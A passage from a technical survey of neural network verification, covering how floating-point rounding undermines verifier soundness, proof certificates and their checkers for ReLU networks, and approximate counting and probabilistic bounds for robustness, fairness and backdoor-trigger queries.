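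Several studies turned rounding errors into working attacks on verifiers. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Jia and Rinard showed that even an ordinary trained network can be vulnerable by searching for inputs that broke a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, published the same year by Zombori and colleagues, describes a network built so that numerical errors inside the verifier hide the network's misbehavior. Very small changes to the network's weights defeated this attack.

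These attacks exploit two gaps. In one, the verifier's rounding leads it to a wrong conclusion about the exact formula. A tool can close this gap by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers say it is sound in this sense on a CPU, but in 2026 they entered it on a machine with a GPU, which their statement doesn't cover.

The other gap is between the exact formula and the deployed program, and careful rounding inside the verifier doesn't close it. A verifier that uses 64-bit numbers would correctly compute t = 1 in the example, while the 32-bit program still gets 0. Szász and colleagues made this argument in 2025 in *No Soundness in the Real World*. They built networks that change their behavior based on features of the system running them, such as the order and precision of its additions. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

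The gap seems to matter less often for networks that nobody designed to exploit rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* translated VNN-COMP networks into C programs and reran the known counterexamples. At least one still worked for 206 of the 208 queries with a SAT answer, while all eleven for the other two failed. This is little evidence about UNSAT answers, since rerunning old counterexamples would not reveal a new violation created by a rounding error.

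### How close a counterexample has to be

Rounding also makes it harder to judge a SAT answer. In 2025 the VNN-COMP organizers found that a network could give different outputs for the same counterexample on different hardware, so the counterexample might violate the property on a team's machine but not on the organizers'. Kaulen and colleagues therefore added the second count with a small tolerance.

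The tolerance turned some accepted UNSAT answers into errors. SobolBox's UNSAT total fell by 382, from 1,122 to 740, and its errors rose by the same number. For NeuralSAT, CORA, NNV and PyRAT too, the rise in errors equals the fall in UNSAT answers. These answers weren't necessarily wrong about the original property, because a tolerance changes the property being checked.

The two-neuron network from earlier has a maximum output of 0.5, so the property that its output never reaches 0.50005 holds, and UNSAT is correct. But with a tolerance of 0.0001, the input that gives 0.5 counts as a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues point out that under the older rules, two tools could give opposite answers to the same query and both be right.

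In 2026 the organizers therefore stopped allowing any tolerance on the inputs. A counterexample within the 0.0001 output margin now earns points but can't prove another tool wrong. Running every counterexample on a CPU in one fixed version of the software makes the verdict reproducible but doesn't guarantee that it matches the exact formula.

An auditor can test a SAT answer more simply, by running the counterexample on the deployed system. For UNSAT answers, it helps to prove the property with a margin. If the rounding error in the output can never exceed 0.01, a proof that the output stays below 0.59 guarantees that the program's output stays below 0.6. Somebody still has to establish that limit on the error, and in the crafted network above, the error is as large as the signal.

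### Verifying the C code directly

The more thorough solution is to verify the program instead of the formula. General software verifiers already analyze C code, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tests how well they do this on a set of C programs called NeuroCodeBench 2.0. The property is known to hold in 450 of the programs and fail in 462.

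One program checks SoftSign, a function used in some neurons and defined as x/(|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic, a larger input never gives a smaller output, but in 32-bit arithmetic it can. An input of 15 gives 0.9375, while an input about three millionths larger gives 0.93749994. The right answers for functions like this one came from trying every possible 32-bit input.

Each of the eight verifiers had up to 900 seconds of processor time per program. On average, the tools gave a correct answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong answer for 3% and no answer for the rest.

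| Verifier | Correct | False UNSAT | False SAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 0 | 121 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 0 | 82 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 0 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 0 | 12 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the wrong answers were false alarms. Many occurred because programs called library functions, such as the exponential, without including their code, so the verifier didn't know exactly what the functions return. Supplying the code of one such library eliminated nearly all of CBMC's and Pinaka's wrong answers on the programs that call these functions. It also led CPAChecker and PeSCo to answer more queries, but most of their answers were wrong.

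Only PeSCo gave false UNSAT answers. All ten were on the SAT ReLU networks, where it gave no correct answers.

Known answers also exposed a bug in ESBMC, a tool that the NeuroCodeBench team helps to develop. Around 2022 and 2023, an error in one of ESBMC's algorithms made it declare many unsafe programs safe. The team found the error only after releasing the first version of NeuroCodeBench, and the number of wrong answers then dropped from 295 to zero. The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 programs correctly but got ten wrong, while the 2026 version solved 114 and got none wrong.

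Software verifiers are still far from handling networks of useful size. On the SAT ReLU programs, ESBMC solved every network with five inputs, four of those with eight inputs and none of the larger ones. At VNN-COMP, four verifiers that work on the exact formula settled all the SAT ReLU queries, which had up to 100 inputs. For now, an auditor who wants a proof about a realistic network has to accept one about an idealized version of it, because verifiers can only handle the actual code of tiny networks.

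### Which faults a certificate would expose

A certificate helps with some of these faults and leaves others untouched.

| Fault | Does checking a certificate expose it? |
|---|---|
| The verifier discards a case that contains a counterexample | Yes, because that case has no valid proof |
| The verifier's own rounding invalidates a step of the proof | Yes, if the checker uses exact fractions |
| The verifier calculates a wrong limit before the proof begins | Only if the checker also demands a proof of the limit |
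| The verifier misreads the network or the property | Only if the checker reads the original files itself |
| The deployed program rounds differently from the formula | No, unless the proof covers the program's arithmetic |

The first two rows cover the most dangerous errors in the competition results, which are false UNSAT answers caused by search bugs or careless arithmetic. Requiring certificates would also have ruled out SobolBox's 204 UNSAT answers, because a set of samples doesn't contain a proof.

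There is a realistic risk that a verifier will misread the property it is meant to check. Until 2026, VNN-COMP's property format had no precisely defined syntax and no standard parser. Each team wrote its own parser, and the tools differed subtly in what they accepted. If a proof checker relies on the verifier's reading of the file, it can accept a valid proof of the wrong property. The new version of the format has a formal grammar and shared parsers, which should make such mistakes rarer.

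SV-COMP, the yearly competition for software verifiers, penalizes answers about C code that come without a valid proof, but it checks those proofs with other software verifiers, which can also be wrong about rounding. NeuroCodeBench therefore ignored the proofs and compared each answer with the known correct one. This isn't possible in an audit, where the correct answer isn't known beforehand.

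## Experiments on certificates for ReLU networks

An auditor can use a certificate to check an UNSAT answer without knowing the right answer beforehand. The verifier must be able to write the certificate, and a checker must be able to process it in a reasonable time. Researchers have measured both since 2022, mostly on small networks and mostly with one verifier, Marabou.

### Recording a proof costs little

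When Isac and colleagues added certificates to Marabou in 2022, they knew of no other neural network verifier that produced proofs. They tested four properties on each of 45 ACAS Xu aircraft networks, and Marabou returned UNSAT for 113 of the 180 queries. Writing the certificates made Marabou 5.7% slower on average, and checking a certificate took 66.5% less time than solving the query. They turned off the bound-tightening methods that could not yet record proofs, so the slowdown compared with Marabou at its fastest may be larger.

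The 113 certificates had more than 1.46 million leaves in total. The check failed on 77 leaves, or about one in 19,000. But a certificate is valid only if all its leaves are valid, and the 77 failures were spread over 16 certificates, so only 97 of the 113 (86%) passed.

Isac and colleagues then gave each failed leaf to cvc5, a general SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic. It confirmed all 77 in under 20 seconds each, so Marabou's results for these cases were correct and only the weights it recorded were wrong. But in preliminary tests by Isac and colleagues for their later verifier, Picid, cvc5 didn't solve a single whole ACAS Xu query in two hours. It therefore makes sense to use a fast verifier to split a query into cases, and a slower, more reliable solver only for the few cases with numerical trouble.

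### The price of a formally verified checker

Marabou's own checker is an ordinary C++ program that rounds its numbers, so it could accept a bad certificate. Desmartin and colleagues measured the overhead of replacing it with their Imandra checker, which has a proof of correctness and uses exact arithmetic. They used 276 certificates for a network that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide, and 180 for a robot's navigation controller. Both checkers accepted all 456 certificates.

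| | Collision prediction | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLUs in the network | 137 | 32 |
| Marabou solves the query | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Original checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Imandra checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

(Times are averages per query.)

The Imandra checker took almost five times as long as Marabou needed to solve the query, and roughly 900 to 8,000 times as long as the original checker. Desmartin and colleagues attribute the slowness mainly to exact arithmetic and their data structures. They stored the numbers in lists, which are convenient for proving theorems but slow to search, and they expect better structures to make the checker much faster.

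The experiment was also easy, because it excluded the 50 certificates that were 5 MB or larger and did not use the lemmas about ReLUs that Marabou needs for harder queries. So far, the evidence for a fully verified checker covers networks with at most 137 ReLUs.

### Making certificates smaller

Marabou stores its lemmas about ReLUs, each with its own list of weights, before it is clear whether the finished proof will need them. On ACAS Xu, the average certificate contained about 300,000 lists of weights, and Marabou often ran out of memory while building a certificate.

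*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that removes unnecessary lemmas. At each leaf, the weighted sum of the equations uses only some of the variables' limits. The program finds the lemmas that supplied those limits, then the lemmas those relied on, and so on back to the original query. It can delete any lemma that it doesn't reach from any leaf.

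Some of the remaining lemmas are also unnecessary, because the bound at a leaf is often stronger than a contradiction requires. In the paper's toy example, the weighted sum at a leaf is at most −2, and any negative upper bound would give a contradiction. One lemma had tightened a limit from 1 to 0. Without it, the sum is still at most −1, so the lemma can be dropped. The program drops lemmas one at a time, starting with the one that affects the sum least, and stops before the contradiction would be lost.

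The table shows the results for both steps together.

| Benchmark | Lists of weights, before | After | Checking time, before | After | Change in Marabou's running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66.4 s | 7.8 s | +10.7% |
| CERSYVE (control systems) | 163,592 | 51,284 | 13.8 s | 2.6 s | +6.9% |
| CORA (digit images) | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 s | 266 s | +23.9% |
| MaxLeaky (wine types) | 55,343 | 34,853 | 2.7 s | 1.9 s | −1.9% |
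| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,017 | 0.32 s | 0.11 s | +5.4% |
| SafeNLP (sentences) | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 s | 0.96 s | +1.7% |

(Sizes and times are averages over the queries that every version of the tool solved.)

The memory savings let Marabou finish queries it had previously failed on. With a 16 GB limit, the old version ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries and proved 82 properties. Tracing the lemmas alone eliminated all the memory failures and raised the number of proofs to 107. Adding the second step made the certificates smaller still but gave only 104 proofs, with 11 memory failures. On MaxLeaky, where the certificates shrank least, the number of proofs fell from 163 to 162.

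The CORA row suggests that certificates for larger networks may take much longer to check. The CORA certificates originally had a sixth as many lists of weights as those for ACAS Xu, but checking them took 25 times as long, or about 150 times as long per list. The CORA network has 1,750 ReLUs and the ACAS Xu networks have 300, so each list covers many more equations. Isac and colleagues also suspect that the time depends on how many of the weights are zero.

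Removing lemmas doesn't remove leaves from the proof tree. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the size of Marabou's proof tree depends heavily on the number of splits. Abstraction addresses this problem by proving the property for a smaller network used in place of the original.

Suppose a network adds ReLU(x − 0.5) and ReLU(x − 0.6). Replacing the sum with 2 ReLU(x − 0.5) gives a smaller network, in which the verifier has one ReLU to split instead of two. The new term is never smaller than the sum, so if the smaller network stays below some threshold, the original does too. The certificate has to prove that the smaller network stays below the threshold and that the replacement never lowers the output, which is easy here because x − 0.6 is always less than x − 0.5. If the replacement is too crude, the verifier has to add detail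 and try again, as in Pulina and Tacchella's method.

### Picid: a SAT solver in charge of Marabou

Picid, by Isac and colleagues, uses CaDiCaL, a leading SAT solver, to choose ReLU cases. After each choice, Marabou tightens the limits on other neurons and reports any further ReLUs whose case is now determined. When CaDiCaL undoes a choice, Marabou restores the earlier limits. The two programs communicate through a standard interface called IPASIR-UP, so another SAT solver that supports it could replace CaDiCaL.

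Picid gets its clauses from the same tracing procedure that shrinks certificates. Starting from a contradiction, it traces the limits back through the lemmas and includes in the clause only the CaDiCaL choices it reaches. If it can drop a lemma, it can often drop the choices behind that lemma too. Each clause comes with its proof. Other verifiers that learn clauses either use simpler ones or, after finding a contradiction, rerun the solver to shorten the clause.

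The experiment used four VNN-COMP benchmarks. Three, ACAS Xu, CERSYVE and SafeNLP, have networks of 64 to 300 neurons, and the fourth, MNIST_FC, has digit classifiers with 512 or 1,024. Each query was limited to 32 GB of memory and to 30 or 90 minutes, depending on the benchmark. Picid ran once on a single core and once on 16 cores, with the query split among parallel workers. For comparison, the team adapted ordinary Marabou to write proofs in Alethe, the format Picid uses.

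The proofs were checked by Carcara, an independent checker that uses exact arithmetic but isn't formally verified. Philipp runs two separately written checkers so that a false certificate would have to pass both. An auditor could do something similar with these proofs, because other programs also read the Alethe proof format.

| Benchmark and tool | SAT | UNSAT | Solving an UNSAT query | Checking its proof | Valid / holey / invalid proofs |
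|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ACAS Xu (180 queries)** | | | | | |
| Marabou | 40 | 84 | 647 s | 566 s | 83 / 0 / 0 |
| Picid | 41 | 98 | 256 s | 173 s | 97 / 1 / 0 |
| Picid, 16 cores | 45 | 109 | 147 s | 329 s | 96 / 1 / 0 |
| **CERSYVE (20 queries)** | | | | | |
| Marabou | 10 | 8 | 253 s | 272 s | 5 / 3 / 0 |
| Picid | 9 | 9 | 90 s | 80 s | 6 / 2 / 1 |
| Picid, 16 cores | 9 | 10 | 56 s | 200 s | 7 / 1 / 2 |
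| **SafeNLP (1,080 queries)** | | | | | |
| Marabou | 576 | 204 | 115 s | 232 s | 158 / 0 / 0 |
| Picid | 626 | 249 | 19 s | 50 s | 203 / 0 / 0 |
| Picid, 16 cores | 635 | 267 | 9 s | 70 s | 221 / 0 / 0 |
| **MNIST_FC (540 queries)** | | | | | |
| Marabou | 37 | 166 | 336 s | 37 s | 158 / 0 / 0 |
| Picid | 30 | 212 | 58 s | 9 s | 204 / 0 / 0 |
| Picid, 16 cores | 63 | 200 | 52 s | 24 s | 192 / 0 / 0 |

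(Times are averages over the queries that all three solved. A holey proof has steps marked as unproved, and all its other steps passed.)

On one core, Picid solved UNSAT queries 2.5 to 6 times as fast as Marabou. It was less consistent at finding counterexamples, and on the digit classifiers it took almost twice as long as Marabou and found fewer. Extra cores cut Picid's solving time on ACAS Xu by less than half and nearly doubled the checking time. On MNIST_FC, Picid produced 12 fewer proofs with the extra cores. The team says checking was slower because each worker writes its own part of the proof and can't reuse clauses that the others have learned.

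### What the 99.9% figure counts

Isac and colleagues write that more than 99.9% of Picid's proofs are valid, but the counts in their table work out to 99.2%. On one core, 510 of the 514 proofs with a check result are valid, and on 16 cores, 516 of 520 are.

The 99.9% can't be a share of queries, because four proofs in the single-core run were holey or invalid, and four is more than 0.1% even of all 1,820 queries in the experiment. The paper doesn't specify what the figure measures. It may be a share of the individual steps or cases within the proofs. The choice of unit can matter a lot. In Marabou's results from 2022, more than 99.99% of the leaves passed but only 86% of the certificates did. An auditor should ask for the figure per certificate, because one bad case can hide a counterexample.

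On one core, 54 of the 568 UNSAT answers have no check result, and on 16 cores, 66 of 586 have none. This could be because Picid writes no proof when its preprocessing settles the query, or because the check exceeded the time or memory limit. The table doesn't separate the two cases. However, all three configurations share the same preprocessing, and each has 46 unchecked answers on SafeNLP and 8 on MNIST_FC, so preprocessing probably accounts for these 54.

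The other unchecked answers are all on ACAS Xu, where Marabou has one and Picid on 16 cores has 12. These checks more likely ran out of time or memory, especially since the parallel proofs take longer to check.

Counting the unchecked answers, 510 of the 568 UNSAT answers on one core (90%) came with a completely valid certificate. The queries that preprocessing settles are presumably easy, and proofs for them shouldn't be hard to produce, but for now an auditor has to take those answers on trust.

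### The wrong answer that the certificate exposed

Most of Picid's problems occurred on the 20 CERSYVE queries. On one, Picid returned UNSAT although Marabou had found a counterexample. Picid's certificate for this answer was holey because the weights for some cases had failed Picid's own test.

Carcara accepted all the other steps, so unless the mistake happened before the proof began, any counterexample had to be in one of the marked cases, and an auditor could have searched only those.

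Two other CERSYVE queries, which only Picid reported as UNSAT, had invalid proofs. The queries may still be UNSAT, but nobody has established this yet. The separate checker found the errors after Picid's own test had missed them, since that test would otherwise have marked the steps as holes.

The ACAS Xu query whose proof has a gap also caused numerical problems in the earlier experiments. The failures therefore seem to cluster in a few numerically difficult networks, and a low average failure rate is weak evidence that proofs will succeed for a new network of this kind.

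### Why the fastest tools write no detailed proofs

The bounds that the leading GPU tools compute are weighted sums, so in principle these tools could write down their weights as Marabou does.

The two-neuron network f = p − 2q from earlier shows what a certificate would need. Bound propagation used the lines p ≤ (x + 1)/2 and q ≥ 0.25(x − 0.5) to show that f is at most 0.75. The line for q is easy to justify because it is the sum of q ≥ 0 with weight 0.75 and q ≥ x − 0.5 with weight 0.25, and both of these always hold for a ReLU. The line for p is correct only if x lies between −1 and 1, which the query guarantees in this example.

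In a deeper network, the verifier itself calculates the corresponding limits on a neuron from the limits in earlier layers. The certificate would need to prove the limits for every neuron whose line it uses, as well as the earlier limits used to calculate them. A split can change the limits, and some of the proofs then have to change too. Isac and colleagues plan to extend their certificates to this family of methods, but they call the task inherently more complex because the certificate has to prove the straight-line approximations as well as the sums.

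Rounding makes certification harder. Graphics processors are fastest with short number formats, which round more coarsely, and a bound that barely clears the threshold may miss it when a checker recomputes it exactly. Tool developers also have little reason to do the extra work of producing proofs while VNN-COMP gives the same points for an UNSAT answer with or without one.

Another approach is to prove the method correct once instead of certifying every answer. According to the Picid paper, Singh and colleagues do this for verifiers whose rules are written in a special-purpose language. This would catch a wrong rule for approximating a ReLU, but not a bug that makes a tool's code depart from the written rules. A certificate for the individual answer could catch such a bug.

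### Certificates for the fast tools that record only the cases

*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* reports the only experiment in this section with certificates from leading GPU tools. It modified NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN to write activation pattern trees, which avoid the problem by leaving out the arithmetic. The checker is a Python program of about 800 lines that relies on Gurobi.

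The test set had 400 queries, 25 for each of 16 image classifiers, and the correct answer to every query was UNSAT. Eight of the classifiers were convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights all over an image, and the other eight were fully connected. Verifying the property, writing the certificate and checking it had a combined time limit of 1,000 seconds.

| | Fully connected (200 queries) | Convolutional (200 queries) |
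|---|---|---|
| Neurons per network | 64–3,072 | 320–3,920 |
| Parameters per network | 27,000–1.7 million | 41,000–180,000 |
| Marabou with its own checker | 69 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT with the Gurobi-based checker | 186 | 177 |

NeuralSAT's total of 363 is 91% of the 400 queries, compared with 18% for Marabou. The comparison somewhat favors NeuralSAT, because the test left out ACAS Xu, where Marabou's certificates have had most of their success. The paper excluded ACAS Xu on the grounds that verifiers can settle its queries without splitting ReLUs. The test also used only queries already known to be UNSAT, so an auditor shouldn't expect to reach 91% on queries nobody has solved before.

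The method also worked for α,β-CROWN. Across two versions of each tool, the checker confirmed 93.7% to 99.4% of the certificates it received.

These certificates are short, with an average of 95 cases from the best version of NeuralSAT and 230 from the best version of α,β-CROWN, but they leave more work for the checker. The program that Gurobi has to solve for each case still had about 600 undecided ReLUs on average in NeuralSAT's certificates and about 400 in α,β-CROWN's. Gurobi may have to search through many more cases to solve one of these programs, and the certificate contains no record of that search. An auditor who accepts the result is therefore relying on a second solver's agreement with the first. This agreement is some evidence for the result, because the two solvers work differently and are unlikely to share a bug, but Gurobi also rounds its numbers.

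The evidence that the checker is correct is weaker than a proof in Imandra. The paper gives a pen-and-paper argument that its algorithm is correct and tests the code with CrossHair, a tool that explores a program's possible paths only to a limited depth.

Nobody has compared this approach directly with Picid. Picid's developers expected NeuralSAT to be faster but to produce much less detailed proofs. Technical problems kept them from generating and checking any of NeuralSAT's proofs.

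### How far certified networks lag behind in size

The more a certificate proves, the smaller the networks on which researchers have tried it.

| What backs the UNSAT answer | Largest network in the experiments |
|---|---|
| Marabou proof, checked by the verified checker in Imandra | 137 ReLUs |
| Alethe proof, checked by Carcara | 1,024 neurons |
| Marabou proof, checked by Marabou's own checker | 1,750 ReLUs |
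| List of cases, checked with Gurobi | 3,920 neurons |
| No certificate | VGGNet16, with 138 million parameters |

(Binarized networks, for which Yang and colleagues certify answers by other means, are not included.)

The network with 1,750 ReLUs has a little under 600,000 parameters, judging by its layer sizes, so VGGNet16 has about 240 times as many. The gap in neurons is wider, since verifiers that don't produce certificates now handle networks with millions of them.

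The speed gap is just as large on networks of the same size. At VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 queries about the SafeNLP sentence classifiers with a 20-second limit per query. Picid solved 902 with 16 cores and 30 minutes per query. For ACAS Xu, three competition tools solved every query within 116 seconds, while Picid solved 154 of 180 within 90 minutes.

In their work on smaller certificates, Isac and colleagues included every VNN-COMP benchmark that Marabou could reasonably handle while recording proofs. There were four, and they used only a subset of one.

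Part of the gap may be easier to close than one would expect from the parameter counts. Some of the VGGNet16 queries change only one pixel, which leaves few ReLUs undecided, so they might need few splits. The certificate could then have few leaves, but the weights in each leaf would still have to cover a very large number of neurons. On the CORA network, which has 1,750 ReLUs, checking an average certificate took over four minutes even after minimization.

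## Experiments on counting and probability

Robustness queries are often satisfiable, and an UNSAT certificate is no help for those. Yang and colleagues worked with 960 queries about whether flipping a few pixels can change the label a binarized network gives an image. Only 125 have no counterexample. For the other 835, a count is needed to show how common the failures are.

### Counting by random halving

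A solver can't list the solutions of a formula one at a time if there are 2⁶⁰ of them. An approximate counter randomly cuts the set of solutions roughly in half, and repeats this until few enough remain to list. It then counts those and doubles the count once for each cut to estimate the total.

The binarized neuron from the theory section, which fires when x₁ + ¬x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2, shows how this works. It fires on four of its eight possible inputs: (0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). To halve this set, the counter picks some of the variables at random and adds a parity constraint, which requires the number of ones among them to be odd, or to be even. Suppose it picks all three. Odd parity keeps (0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), so the estimate is 2 × 3 = 6. Even parity keeps only (1, 0, 1), so the estimate is 2. The average of the two estimates is 4, the true count.

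The counter could have drawn 16 different constraints, since there are eight ways to pick the variables and two parities.

| Solutions kept | Estimate | Constraints that give it (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 |

Each solution survives a random parity constraint with probability ½, so the estimates average out to the true count. Any two solutions survive independently of each other, which keeps the number of survivors close to its average. If the expected number of survivors is 50, the standard deviation is at most √50, or about 7.

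The user chooses a tolerance ε and a permitted failure probability δ. If N is the true number of solutions, the counter returns a number c such that

N/(1 + ε) ≤ c ≤ (1 + ε)N

with probability at least 1 − δ, which is called the confidence. The usual settings are ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, so the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the truth at least 80% of the time.

For the neuron, that tolerance accepts an estimate of 4 or 6, which 10 of the 16 constraints give, so a single run succeeds 62.5% of the time. The counter repeats the run with new constraints and returns the median, which is wrong only if most of the runs err in the same direction. The median of nine runs is within the tolerance about 88% of the time. Tan, Yang and colleagues proved in *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (2024) that a run fails with probability at most 0.36 on any formula if ε is at most 1. Nine runs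 are therefore enough for 80% confidence.

*A Scalable Approximate Model Counter* (Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, 2013) introduced ApproxMC, the first program to give this kind of guarantee for large formulas made of clauses. At ε = 0.8, ApproxMC adds parity constraints only if there are at least 73 solutions, so in practice it would count the neuron's four solutions exactly. It uses a SAT solver to find the solutions one at a time, ruling out each one before searching for the next, until the solver returns UNSAT.

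### Robustness, triggers and fairness in binarized networks

Baluta and colleagues used ApproxMC to count inputs of 84 binarized networks with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters. Some classify handwritten digits, shrunk to 10 × 10 black-and-white pixels, and others predict from a 66-bit census record whether a person earns more than $50,000. Turning neurons into clauses adds helper variables. If a helper variable can be either true or false for the same input, a naive counter counts that input twice, so their tool counts only distinct inputs. It finished 1,025 of 1,056 queries within the 24-hour limit for each.

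For each of 30 test images, the robustness experiment counted how many ways of flipping a few pixels change the network's label.

| Hidden neurons | Test accuracy | Label changes, up to 2 flips | Label changes, exactly 5 flips | Timeouts at 5 flips (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 11.1% | 22.3% | 0 |
| 50 + 20 | 79% | 15.6% | 27.9% | 0 |
| 100 + 50 | 80% | 10.3% | 24.0% | 4 |
| 200 + 100 + 100 | 88% | 13.2% | 38.7% | 17 |

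The most accurate network looks the least robust at five flips, but its average covers only the 13 images for which the counter finished.

Baluta and colleagues also retrained the networks on attacked images, which should make them more robust. In 11 of 16 cases, the retrained network had more estimated failing images than the original. Most of these differences are small, such as 615 against 561, and the guarantee allows each count to be off by a factor of 1.8, so it can't establish which network has more failing images. The actual errors are probably much smaller, because tightening the tolerance from 0.8 to 0.1 in a few test queries barely changed the estimates, although it took about 16 times as long.

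A counter is unnecessary for up to two flips, because only 5,051 images lie within two flips of a 100-pixel image. A program can run a small network on all of them in about a second and get the exact number. About 75 million images lie at exactly five flips, which is still manageable for a network with 50,000 parameters.

The queries about hidden triggers cover far larger sets. The counter computes how many of the 2⁹⁶ possible images that contain the trigger pattern get the label the attacker chose. In one network, the trigger worked on 77.7% of the test images that contained it but on only 0.19% of all possible images with it. The low figure is not reassuring, because almost all of the 2⁹⁶ images look like static and an attacker would put the trigger on a normal picture.

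The fairness queries change only one attribute in a census record. In the network with a single layer of 100 hidden neurons, changing "female" to "male" raised the predicted income class for 9.13% of all possible records and lowered it for 2.07%. These figures are far enough apart to establish the direction of the bias even if each is off by a factor of 1.8, the most the guarantee allows. In the largest network, the change raised the prediction for 5.84% of records and lowered it for 10.19%, and these figures are too close to establish the direction under the same guarantee.

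### When sampling is cheaper

An auditor could instead draw inputs at random, run the network on each and record how often it violates the property. If the sample is large enough to contain ten violations on average, the estimated rate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true rate about 93% of the time, which is better than the counter's usual guarantee. The number of runs needed depends only on how rare violations are.

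| Share of inputs that violate the property | Runs needed for ten expected violations |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 10 million |
| 1 in 2⁴⁰ | 11 trillion |

Nearly all the rates that Baluta and colleagues report are above 0.1%, so running the network on a few thousand random inputs would have given estimates about as good as those their counter took hours to produce. Sampling also has practical advantages for an outside auditor. It doesn't require the network's weights, it tests the deployed program, including its rounding, and it can use inputs drawn from real data instead of treating every pattern of pixels as equally likely.

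Sampling fails when violations are very rare. Suppose a network violates the property only when 40 particular input bits have one combination of values. At a million runs per second, the 11 trillion runs in the last row would take about four months. After a million runs without a violation, an auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the violation rate is below about 3 in a million.

Baluta and colleagues give this as their reason for not sampling. A SAT solver searches for violations directly rather than relying on random samples to hit them, and in their experiments the running time didn't depend noticeably on how common the counted inputs were. However, they show that no method can always be fast and always meet the guarantee unless NP = RP, which most researchers think is false. A counter can still time out on a rare trigger, particularly if the developer has hidden it with cryptography.

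### Counting the unsafe inputs of a ReLU network

Parity constraints suit inputs made of bits. For ReLU networks, Marzari and colleagues divide the input set into boxes and use an ordinary verifier to query whether each box contains a violation and whether it contains an input that satisfies the property. The whole box is safe if the first query returns UNSAT, and unsafe if the second does. Otherwise they cut the box in two and repeat. The exact count is the total size of the unsafe boxes.

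The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of inputs. On networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, the exact count took three to four hours. With five or ten inputs, it hadn't finished after 24 hours.

The same paper therefore describes an approximate method, also based on random halving. The method samples some violations in a box, cuts the box so that about half of them fall on each side, and keeps one side at random. After s cuts, the box is small enough to count its violations exactly, and multiplying that count by 2ˢ gives an estimate of the total. The estimate is correct on average even if the cuts are badly placed.

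A single estimate can still be far too high, so the method lowers each one by 1.4% and takes the smallest of 350 as a lower bound. Any one lowered estimate can exceed the true number with a probability of up to 98.6%, but the chance that all 350 do so is at most 0.986³⁵⁰, or about 0.8%. Counting the safe inputs the same way gives an upper bound on the unsafe ones. Marzari and colleagues state a confidence of at least 99% for the resulting interval. But each end has up to a 0.8% chance of being wrong, so the guarantee for both together is closer to 98.4%.

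The method was tested on an ACAS Xu property that fails for 34 of the 45 aircraft networks. The property requires that "clear of conflict" never get the highest score when the intruder is distant and much slower than the aircraft. The method took about four hours per network.

| Network | Share of inputs that violate the property |
|---|---|
| 2_1 | 0.45% to 5.01% |
| 2_3 | 1.23% to 4.21% |
| 2_4 | 0.74% to 3.43% |
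| 2_5 | 1.67% to 4.10% |
| 2_7 | 2.35% to 5.22% |

One purpose of counting, according to the paper, is to choose the safest of several networks that all fail. These intervals all overlap, so they can't identify the safest network here, but they do show that violations are common enough for sampling to find them easily.

### Branch and bound for probabilities

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, compute guaranteed bounds on the probability that the condition holds. Their program also cuts the input set into boxes, but uses bound propagation on each box instead of a complete verifier. If this shows that the condition holds throughout a box, the program adds the box's probability to a lower bound, which starts at 0. If it shows that the condition fails throughout the box, the program subtracts the box's probability from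 an upper bound, which starts at 1. The program cuts the undecided boxes again, starting with the most probable.

The two-neuron network f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5) from earlier is a simple test case. Suppose x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and we want the probability that the output is at least 0.2. This happens when x is between 0.2 and 0.8, so the true probability is 0.3.

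| Width of the smallest boxes | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.3125 |
| 0.03125 | 0.28125 | 0.3125 |

The first cut settles the left half, where the output is always 0. After that, only the boxes around x = 0.2 and x = 0.8 stay undecided for long. An auditor who wants to know whether the probability is below one third can stop at a width of 0.0625. If the threshold were exactly 0.3, the bounds would keep tightening around it without ever settling the question. Boetius and colleagues exclude such cases from their proof that the method is complete. The proof also doesn't cover the rule for choosing cuts that performed best in their experiments, but it does cover a variant that performed about as well.

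The program can also handle inputs that aren't equally likely, as long as it can calculate the probability that an input falls in a given box. In a study of how often ACAS Xu networks withstand random disturbances, it took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool on faster hardware. The bounds are guaranteed only in exact arithmetic, because the program doesn't yet account for its own rounding errors.

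The method splits only on the inputs, not the neurons, so it works best with few inputs. The paper's hardest benchmark uses census data with one to eight inputs and networks of up to 10,000 neurons, and the program solved seven of its eight problems within an hour. The method is far from able to handle an image with thousands of pixels.

### Weighted counting and Bayesian networks

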